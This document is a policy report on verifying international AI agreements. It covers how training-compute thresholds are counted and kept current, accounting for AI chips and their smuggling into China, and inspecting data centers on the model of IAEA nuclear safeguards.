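- 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards success
- 1.5 × 10²⁵ on generating private training data with another model
- 0.5 × 10²⁵ on training a "reward model" to score its answers
- 3 × 10²⁵ on experiments that failed

| Counting rule | Total (FLOP) | Over 10²⁶? |
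|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7 × 10²⁵ | No |
| New York: adds reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| EU guidelines: also add private synthetic data | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Everything the project used | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The New York figure excludes compute used to generate data, though the statute leaves open whether that is part of the training run. The Commission does not count compute used for reward models, failed experiments, safety tests or generating synthetic data that anyone can download. But if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

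The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so the developer in this example could honestly report about 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and appear to be under a 10²⁶ threshold. An agreement with the same margin would need a reporting threshold of about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to catch every run above 10²⁶.

The totals diverge further when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a company takes a model that cost 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. In New York the model appears to pass 10²⁶, because the count includes the original run. It is less clear that the company becomes a "frontier developer", since that definition also depends on how much compute the company itself used. In the EU, the company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes used more than a third of the original compute. That threshold is 3 × 10²⁵ here, so the company is below it.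 But Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback for companies that can't know or estimate the original figure. For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵, and the same changes would use six times that amount.

According to the California Assembly's summary, the state's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuned models, but only if the original model was already covered.

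### Why a fixed number ages

The compute behind frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold in the coming months. Many of these would be well behind the frontier.

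Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute required fell threefold a year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years. A regulator should therefore raise the threshold to follow only the frontier but lower it to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

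Distillation makes this worse. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the Commission does not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. A student that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train could learn a good deal from a teacher that took 5 × 10²⁶ and still be below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, whereas TPP gives more weight to operations on numbers with more bits. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can perform about twice as many operations in the same time, so the model crosses a FLOP threshold sooner without necessarily having learned twice as much.

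Reinforcement learning and other training after the main run can greatly improve particular skills with a modest amount of compute. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this stage, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. They warn that if developers kept the same base model and improved it mainly in this way, its abilities could improve greatly with little increase in its total compute, and compute thresholds would no longer give early warning. They saw no sign of this in the trends available in 2025.

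Finally, an operator can improve a model's performance without further training by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and keeping the best one. This uses inference compute, which a training threshold does not count. Erben and colleagues think this omission is acceptable in a rule for developers, because the extra computing usually happens later and elsewhere. It is less acceptable in an agreement between states, since a government could train a model just below the limit and then run it on a very large national cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses limits on pre-training as a stand-in for risk, but acknowledges that international rules may later have to focus on inference or post-training.

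### Thresholds as a first filter

The researcher Sara Hooker made several of these criticisms in 2024 and added that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues concede much of this but defend thresholds, arguing that other measures are worse at identifying models that deserve attention before anyone uses them. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. Thresholds also exclude small developers, who cannot afford large training runs.

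The statistical evidence that training compute indicates a model's capability is good but limited. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. Compute is a much poorer guide to how well a model will do a specific task, which is often what a regulator worries about.

A threshold in dollars would have the same weaknesses and some of its own. Erben and colleagues estimate that a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $7 million, but the cost of a given number of operations falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. Regulators would also have to decide whether salaries and failed experiments count toward the cost.

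Erben and colleagues would use a compute threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. A model below the threshold wouldn't count as safe for that reason alone. California's legislators similarly found that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

This defense is convincing for a national regulator, which can correct the filter's mistakes. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. Rival states have no body with those powers unless they create one. Under a strict limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 9 × 10²⁵ is lawful and one of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is a violation, whatever the two models can do. A compute threshold is therefore a much better basis for a notification requirement than for a ban.

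### Keeping the threshold current

The simplest fix is to revise the threshold on a schedule. The recitals of the EU AI Act already call for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission can make them without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. A threshold review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. Revision would probably be harder for two rivals, who must both agree, than for the Commission, which can act alone.

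Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Even then, regulators would have to allow for the compute used in frontier training runs roughly doubling between reviews. The FRONTIER Act would require a review only every two years, and in that time the compute used in frontier runs would grow about 25-fold at the recent rate. The Act would also let officials raise the threshold but never lower it, even if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous.

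An automatic rule would avoid repeated negotiations. Erben and colleagues consider setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, which would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if that run is Grok 4's. They warn that developers would find it hard to plan and might time their disclosures to move the threshold. The rule could still work for choosing which models to examine, but it would not work as a limit on training, because each larger run would raise the limit for the next one.

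Another fix is to use compute to select models and then test what they can do. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which also includes the study by Erben and colleagues, proposes a test that combines scores on general benchmarks, such as the science questions in GPQA-diamond and the programming tasks in HumanEval, and compares the result with a reference model chosen by the regulator. This would catch a small, efficient model that a FLOP count misses, if somebody tested it. But regulators can test a model only once it exists, so the test can't replace a notice before training. Benchmarks also become outdated, and leading models now get close to full marks on several of those in the proposal. The Commission's 2026 plan gave low priority to rules on systemic-risk criteria, so capability tests may lag behind the compute threshold.

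Thresholds based on a site's computing capacity avoid most arguments about what counts toward a model's total compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, whether they used them for pre-training, reinforcement learning or inference. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate or 50,000 at their 8-bit rate, so even this rule needed to specify a number format.

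But a site limit would have to be very strict to replace a limit on training runs. Preventing any single site from completing a 10²⁶ FLOP run within a year would require capping each site at about 7,900 H100s, which would draw around 12 megawatts at New Carlisle's efficiency. New Carlisle is nearly 90 times as large. Even with such a cap, developers could link several small sites together. Site size is more practical as a trigger for declarations and inspections.

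### Recognizing another government's rules

States that can't agree on a single threshold could accept each other's rules instead. In a small example from New York's law, a state office may recognize a federal rule on reporting safety incidents if it is substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule and send New York copies of its reports. A developer that makes this choice and breaks the federal rule also breaks the state's law. The office must withdraw recognition if the federal rule stops being equivalent.

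Governments could treat notices of large training runs in the same way. An EU filing could usually satisfy an American duty to notify, because the EU's threshold is lower and its count includes private synthetic data. An American filing could not generally replace an EU one, because developers would not have to file it for models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Modified models would need separate treatment, because the EU's one-third rule can excuse a company whose model New York would count as frontier.

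A common reporting form may be easier to negotiate than a common rule for calculating total compute. Developers would separately list the compute used for pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any teacher models, with the chip types, hours and number formats. Each government would then add up the items its own law counts. Developers already have to give the total to two significant figures in their EU notices and explain how they estimated it. The common form would let a government change its threshold without reopening the whole agreement, but developers would have to reveal more about their methods than if they reported only a total.

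Recognition also depends on being able to act when a filing is false. New York receives its own copy of each report and can sue the developer. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have that power over a developer from the other country that filed at home, so each would need a way to check the reported chips and hours before relying on the other's filings.

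## Keeping accounts of chips from factory to data center

To judge whether a rival's list of chips is complete, a government has to work out how many chips there should be, using the records that factories, shippers and buyers made as the chips changed hands. The calculation is ordinary stocktaking:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

The verifier subtracts the number of chips that inspectors found from the number on record. A positive difference means that chips are missing, and a negative one means that some arrived without anybody recording them. Nuclear inspectors keep a similar balance for uranium and plutonium.

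The balance works for a single company too. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia's staff catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. The other 50,000 were mostly newer chips, so they amount to about 111,000 H100e, more than the 100,000-chip cluster used as an example throughout this report. The balance doesn't show where the chips missing from those sites went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Kondi (2026) reports in *Covert Compute*, written for the research group C4ADS, that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

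### Who holds the records

| Stage | Record | Who holds it | Independent count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Wafers processed, share of working dies | Foundry (TSMC, SMIC) | Dies the packaging plant received |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks sold to each customer | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory per chip times chips reported |
| Advanced packaging | Finished chips that passed testing | TSMC and other packaging firms | Dies and memory stacks used |
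| Server assembly | Chips received, servers shipped | Firms such as Supermicro and Dell | The chip designer's sales |
| Distributor | Invoices, export licenses, customs forms | Distributor and customs office | Customs data from the importing country |
| Reseller | Invoices, if the reseller keeps them | Reseller | The previous seller's and next buyer's records |
| Data center | Equipment register | Owner or cloud company | A physical count |
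| Retirement | Disposal or resale papers | Owner and recycler | The recycler's list of chips destroyed |

The early stages are the easiest to audit because few companies are involved and each one's output is the next one's input. Suppose a designer reports making a million H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. The memory makers should have sold the designer about 141 million gigabytes. If their records show 160 million, the extra 19 million would be enough for about 135,000 more H200s. The designer may have an innocent explanation, such as spare stock or chips that failed testing, but would have to show auditors the spare memory or the failed chips.

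Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* uses public evidence to estimate the wafers, packaging and memory that went into chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It doesn't cover Huawei. It compares the totals with estimates of supply, and assigns components to the quarter in which factories used them because the finished chips may be sold in a later one.

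Records get worse after server assembly. One American indictment alleges that Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on toward China. According to the indictment, that company couldn't have stored or used so many servers. An auditor could have caught this by comparing the company's purchases with its floor space and power supply. A check at installation offers limited assurance because the buyer can move the servers afterward. In another case, a $120 million order from a broker who supplied a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, but Epoch still counts those 2,400 chips among its smuggling cases.

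Goods in transit and retired chips can cause errors in the accounts even when everybody is honest. An account that listed only working chips at the end of 2025 would have missed the 4 to 8 million H100e that sellers had delivered but owners weren't yet running. As for retirement, Epoch thinks data center chips last three to six years, and an owner could write off a chip that still works. An agreement should therefore require proof that retired chips were destroyed, or keep counting them as stock.

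### How much outsiders can trace

Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners whom Epoch does not name individually. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work could trace many of these, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for.

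The paper calls the units chips, but its total matches Epoch AI's figure for H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably different. "Traced" also overstates what Epoch did. It starts from each designer's estimated sales and divides them among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and spending figures, without matching serial numbers. Epoch says that it assigns ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria". Identifying which building holds the chips is much harder than identifying who owns them. Epoch's catalog of large data centers covered only 15% of the 20.2 million, although it wasn't trying to find smaller data centers.

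Koopmanschap and Barten use one million chips as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The figure is their rough judgment and isn't based on a calculation. It is about 5% of the world's stock, ten times the share that a 100,000-chip cluster would need. Smuggled chips further complicate the accounts because the designers' sales included them, so they must be in the total under the wrong owner.

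Outside estimates of sales also have errors. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* by You, Somala and Edelman (2025) calculates the number of chips sold by dividing Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The Epoch model puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which means about 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Nvidia could easily get the actual number from its own records.

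China would have a harder time checking the American account, because American companies design chips for their own use and don't publish a price or a count. You et al. estimate that Google pays between $9,800 and $14,700 for a TPUv7. At those prices, $12 billion, about what Google spent on all its TPUs in 2025, would buy between 820,000 and 1.2 million of them. Each is worth 2.3 H100e, so uncertainty about the price alone would make the range of a rival's estimate more than 900,000 H100e wide.

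### Two estimates of smuggling

Epoch estimates that smugglers took 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips that leave the legal supply chain and the other on chips on sale inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and investigative journalism, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted or disappeared. Epoch discounts this total for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never arrived, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that investigators have seen about a quarter of the trade. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

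Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, the share of the trade that investigators saw. If 130,000 of the alleged H100e actually reached China and made up a quarter of the total, the total would be about 520,000, close to the median of 530,000. The same 130,000 would imply 1.3 million if investigators had seen 10% of the trade, and about 160,000 if they had seen 80%. There is no direct evidence for the detection rate, which Epoch guessed partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

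The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds the chips of buyers who arrange their own imports, assuming that resellers handle about 82% of the trade. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

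Epoch's combined median is 660,000, which corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. The combined estimate gives more weight to the diversion estimate, which is based on specific quantities, but averaging the two distributions raises the median because both have a long upper tail. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes more than 450,000 smuggled chips as equivalent to one or two leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

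The agreement between the two halves is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because both depend heavily on investigative journalism and share several cases. Apart from Epoch's allowances for undetected trade, both methods could also miss chips that a large company or state laboratory quietly imported for itself. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, fall within Epoch's ranges, but Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from the Center's estimate, and the ChinaTalk estimate also built on the Center's.

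All these figures cover hardware that physically entered China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which is generally legal, but those chips belong in the account of the country where they are located.

### Trade records that don't match

An international shipment should appear twice in official statistics, as an export from one country and an import into another. Analysts call the comparison of these two records mirror statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz applied this method to servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

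The gap is $3.2 billion. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100e, or about $17,700 per H100e. If the whole gap consisted of similar servers at similar prices, it would be about 180,000 H100e. This can't simply be added to the 660,000, because some of the same chips probably passed through Malaysia.

Two countries' figures can differ for innocent reasons. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out. One customs office may record where goods were made while the other records where they were sent, and goods that only pass through a free trade zone may never enter the transit country's export figures. Freight could explain a difference of a few percent, but not a sixfold gap. Transit trade might explain more of it. Most international trade data also use six-digit product codes, which mix AI equipment with other goods (Federal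 Reserve, 2026). Juniewicz therefore calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling.

The method works here partly because the Chinese importer has less reason to lie than the smuggler in Malaysia. The smuggler has to deceive the Malaysian authorities, but selling the chips isn't illegal in China. If an agreement required China to declare every chip, importers with undeclared chips would also have a reason to falsify the Chinese record, and the gap between the two records might close without any reduction in smuggling.

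False descriptions can already hide shipments from the statistics. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 AI servers declared as computer parts in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*. In October they stopped another $12.2 million of servers falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). In 2025 Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips, which give its officers a document to compare with the cargo.

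Searching individual shipping records gives firmer evidence but finds far less. Kondi identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That is under half a percent of the Malaysian gap. Chinese procurement records from a later six-month period showed universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips. Kondi counted only chips that the documents named, and thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher.

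### An account for China

These figures are enough for a rough account of China's chips at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). The opening stock is Epoch's figure of 1.12 million H100e for China, minus Huawei's output and H20s, the weakened chips that Nvidia designed for China. Epoch publishes ranges for Huawei's output and for smuggling. The other ranges are assumptions: plus or minus 50% for the opening stock, plus or minus 20% for legal H20 imports, and up to 100,000 H100e for retired chips.

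| Entry | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, start of 2024 | 190,000 | 95,000 to 285,000 |
| Huawei production, 2024 | 180,000 | 130,000 to 240,000 |
| Huawei production, 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000 to 620,000 |
| Legal H20 imports | 220,000 | 175,000 to 265,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Exports | 0 | None assumed |
| Retirements | −50,000 | −100,000 to 0 |
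| **Expected stock** | **1.73 million** | **about 1.3 to 2.7 million** |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. This is about 950,000 on the upper side and about 400,000 on the lower side. If every entry were wrong in the same direction, the range would widen to between 1.0 and 3.0 million.

If China declared exactly 1.73 million H100e and inspectors found every one, another 950,000 could still exist without contradicting the account. In a single cluster, these would exceed New Carlisle's 700,000 and could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 15 days. That is an upper limit on what the account could miss and a poor estimate of what is there. Many smuggled chips appear to have gone to scattered buyers. One vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

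Smuggling accounts for most of the uncertainty. Without it, the error would be about 150,000 H100e either way, which is still enough to hide a cluster that could repeat the Grok 4 run in a little over three months. So an account built from public sources can't rule out a secret frontier-scale run, but it can expose a large omission. If China declared only its 1.07 million legally acquired and domestically made H100e, the figure would be well below the bottom of the estimated range, and the US would have good grounds to ask about the rest.

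Epoch's figures for Huawei are less certain than its ranges suggest. Most analysts put 2024 production of Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 910B, at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times reported 200,000. For 2025, the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 for all Ascend chips, a quarter of Epoch's. You et al. suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, excluding those with processor dies from TSMC or imported memory. Two governments using different counting rules could therefore differ by 600,000 chips even if both reported honestly.

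The H20 line in the table gives another reason to list each type of chip separately. Chinese companies paid almost $18 billion for H20s totaling 220,000 H100e, or about $82,000 per H100e, compared with $25,000 for an ordinary Hopper chip. An H20 does much less arithmetic than an H100, so there must be far more physical chips than the H100e figure. An inspector with only the H100e total wouldn't know how many chips to expect.

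By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so this stock is four times the account's error without smuggling. Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, so an agreement would have to specify whether chips there count as China's, and from what date. AsiaOne also reports that three Chinese companies had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. An inventory limited to top-end accelerators would omit these cards.

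### Registries and the opening stock

A registry would replace most of these estimates with a record for every chip. The packaging plant would enter each finished chip under a unique identity, with its type and date. The seller and buyer would both report each later transfer, so a missing or mismatched report would show where the chip disappeared. The last entries would record where the owner installed the chip and, eventually, its destruction. The identity should come from a secret key inside the chip, because anyone can copy a printed serial number. A registry holds only what people report, so confirming that a chip is still at its listed site requires an inspection or a location signal.

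Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking of production, and only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. Illegal trade is the weakest part of the account of China's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking every new chip from the factory is technically feasible today. In their scheme, the parties would halt production at any plant they couldn't track.

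That condition is hard to meet for a rival with its own chip industry. The US could read TSMC's records with Taiwan's help, but would need China's permission to see SMIC's. Foreign suppliers' sales records are a partial substitute for the chips Huawei has made so far. Many of those chips contain dies from TSMC or memory from Korean suppliers, so outsiders can use the records to estimate the most Huawei could have finished. These records will become less useful as Huawei uses up its stock of foreign parts. Export controls that push Huawei toward Chinese parts therefore also reduce what outsiders can learn about its output.

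Chips already in use are harder to register than new ones. For American designs, the verifier could start with the designers' and server makers' lists of everything they have shipped, and ask each state to match its declared chips against them. Unclaimed chips would then be listed by type, date and last known buyer, which is far more useful to an investigator than a total. Cloud companies could account for many of these chips from their equipment registers. China would have to supply a similar list of Huawei's shipments, and an American auditor could check it only against foreign suppliers' records and whatever Chinese factories agreed to show.

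Some of the chips that existed when the registry opened would stay unaccounted for, and that gap would remain in the records even if the registry tracked every later chip perfectly. The gap would matter less over time, because no new chips would go missing and the old ones would wear out, mostly within three to six years if Epoch's estimate of chip lifetimes is right. Until then, a state that had hidden several hundred thousand chips before the registry opened could still use them for a large training run.

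## Declaring and inspecting data centers on the model of nuclear safeguards

Somebody has to visit and count registered chips to confirm that they are where their owners say they are. The closest working example is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in which inspectors check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Its main legal texts are INFCIRC/153, the model for agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, and INFCIRC/540, the "Additional Protocol" of 1997, which gave inspectors wider access. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains how inspectors apply both. The agency aims for credible assurance, not certainty, and relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from cheating.

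### What a state declares

Under INFCIRC/153, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere (IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*). If the United States and the United Arab Emirates both signed an AI agreement with the same wording, an American-owned data center in the Emirates would appear on both countries' lists of declared data centers. Inspectors would have to match the lists to avoid counting its chips twice.

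The state sends its first inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that it reports each month's changes within 30 days. It also supplies design information about every plant, including the layout and the routes material takes through it. It must give preliminary details of a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

Inspectors divide plants into "material balance areas". In each area the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and count what is inside, which allows the same stocktaking as for a country's chips. At plants that handle plutonium in loose or liquid form, the measured amounts never match exactly. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. If such a plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that would be 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Where the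 material comes as separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference between the records and the count should be zero. Chips are separate items too, so a data center should be easier to account for than a plutonium plant.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. As the counterpart to the IAEA's itemized inventory, she proposes a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" on each data center, covering chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to require one.

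A chip count needs less than that. The operator would list each chip's type, identity and position, including spares and chips away for repair, and provide a floor plan, the site's power capacity and any planned extensions. A data hall with few doors would work well as a balance area. INFCIRC/153 also lets a state ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process. In a data center, this could be a secret cluster where inspectors mainly count the chips being moved in or out.

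### How many chips, and how soon

Nuclear inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the same time, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

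With compute, the quantity and the deadline depend on each other, because a state can use many chips for a short time or fewer for longer. At the rate assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours.

| Time before inspectors notice | H100s needed for 10²⁶ FLOP | H100s needed for a run of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 413,000 | 2.1 million |
| 30 days | 96,000 | 480,000 |
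| 90 days | 32,000 | 160,000 |
| One year | 7,900 | 40,000 |

If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and inspectors could be sure of noticing missing chips within 30 days, a state would need to hide 96,000 H100e to finish a banned run in that time. Smaller diversions would still matter, because a state that loses its hidden chips halfway through a run keeps the half-trained weights and can finish the run later. A cautious negotiator might set the significant quantity at 8,000 H100e and the detection deadline at three months, in which time a cluster of that size would complete only a quarter of a banned run.

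The IAEA's time estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The equivalent assumption for chips is that a building with power and working software is already in place. Installing chips usually takes a while, which adds some margin.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose a fraction f of the listed chips is missing and an inspector checks n of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is there, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

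P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of a site's declared chips are missing, about 300 random checks give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. They need about 3,000 checks for the same chance if only 0.1% are missing. For a given share of missing chips, the number of checks needed is about the same at a site with a million chips as at one with 100,000.

The IAEA uses a slightly different formula, because its inspectors don't check the same item twice:

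n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D the number missing, and β the risk inspectors accept of overlooking the loss. With 1,000 chips missing from 100,000 and β at 5%, the result is again 300 checks. The agency's usual detection targets of 20%, 50% and 90% would take 23, 70 and 230 checks.

Sampling can fail to detect missing chips if they were removed in groups. Suppose each server holds eight chips and the owner has removed whole servers. An inspector who checks every chip in 38 servers makes 304 checks but has only a 32% chance of finding a gap. Checking one chip in each of 300 servers brings the chance back to 95%. The test also has to detect a dummy or weaker chip installed in place of a declared one. If it does so only 80% of the time, the inspector needs about 375 checks to keep the 95% chance.

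The same arithmetic works for a whole country. If a state declares 2 million chips at 20 sites and 8,000 are missing, about 750 random checks across all the sites, or fewer than 40 per site, give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. This assumes that nobody moves chips between sites during the count.

### One visit to a site with 100,000 chips

A hypothetical data center holds 100,000 H100s, eight to a server, in four halls. It would draw about 160 megawatts if it were as efficient as New Carlisle. Every day, the operator would file a record of the chips that arrived, left or changed places. Some nuclear fuel factories already file similar records, which the IAEA calls "mailbox declarations". Inspectors who arrive at short notice can then check figures that the operator filed before it knew they were coming.

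Ten inspectors arrive with two hours' notice. They ask the operator to stop moving chips and post somebody at each hall's doors. Then they check that the chip totals add up. The previous visit confirmed 98,600 chips, and the records since then show 2,100 arrivals and 700 departures, so the current list should have 100,000 entries. After the operator hands over the list, the inspectors randomly select 300 servers and one chip position in each.

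At each server, a technician opens the case and an inspector looks at the chip. The inspector's device sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the registry. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors match chip identifiers with the declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. If two inspectors need ten minutes per chip, five pairs can check a sample of 300 in ten working hours over two days. A sample of 3,000 would take them 100 hours, and a full count about 3,300. Querying every chip electronically would be much faster, but the responses would pass through the owner's network, so inspectors would still need the physical sample.

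Suppose 297 of 300 sampled chips match, two are replacements that the operator had already recorded, and one is missing without explanation. One missing chip in 300 suggests that about 330 are missing from the whole site, but at 95% confidence the number could be as high as 1,600. The gap could also be a clerical error. After finding a defect, the IAEA draws a further sample. If 1,500 more checks find no others missing, the upper limit falls to about 260 chips.

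A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1,600 H100s five years. But if 20 sites were each missing that many, the 32,000 chips together could finish it in three months, so somebody has to compare the inspection results from every site. Inspectors can also interview staff separately about recent chip movements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that interviews are simple and have precedents, but work only if the people involved can't lie convincingly.

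Before leaving, the team checks its seals and cameras. The IAEA's simpler seals are single-use and have a unique number and markings. Its electronic seals monitor a loop, such as an optical fiber, and record every opening. Inspectors must examine the container as well as the seal and the loop, because someone could cut through the container and leave the seal intact.

Seals would be a nuisance on racks in a busy data center, where technicians often replace failed parts. They make more sense for storerooms and for halls that the owner has agreed to switch off. In working halls, cameras at the doors can record equipment going in and out. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to count the chips in that area again, although the failure doesn't prove that any have left.

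### Notice and random timing

A data center owner who knows when inspectors are coming can temporarily replace missing chips. The IAEA lists borrowing material from another plant among the ways a state might hide a loss, and its inspectors sometimes visit several plants at once so that nobody can show them the same material twice. In the example above, 1% of the chips would fit in 125 servers. A week's notice would give the owner plenty of time to truck those in, but two hours' notice probably wouldn't.

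INFCIRC/153 requires a week's notice for many routine inspections and 24 hours where the plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. It also allows some inspections without notice. The Additional Protocol added access to resolve questions about a state's declarations and to check for undeclared material. Notice for this access is usually at least 24 hours, but can be as little as two hours when inspectors already visiting a nuclear site ask to see another part of it, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021).

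The agency gained these rights after discovering undeclared nuclear work in states whose declared sites it had been inspecting. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq's weapons program turned out to be far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. An AI agreement would face the same problem of undeclared sites, and Baker and colleagues treat accounting for known data centers and ruling out hidden ones as separate tasks.

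The Additional Protocol extends inspectors' access to "[a]ny location specified by the Agency", according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. But inspectors may not use this access to routinely check everything a state has declared, and a state that can't provide access to some locations may try to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

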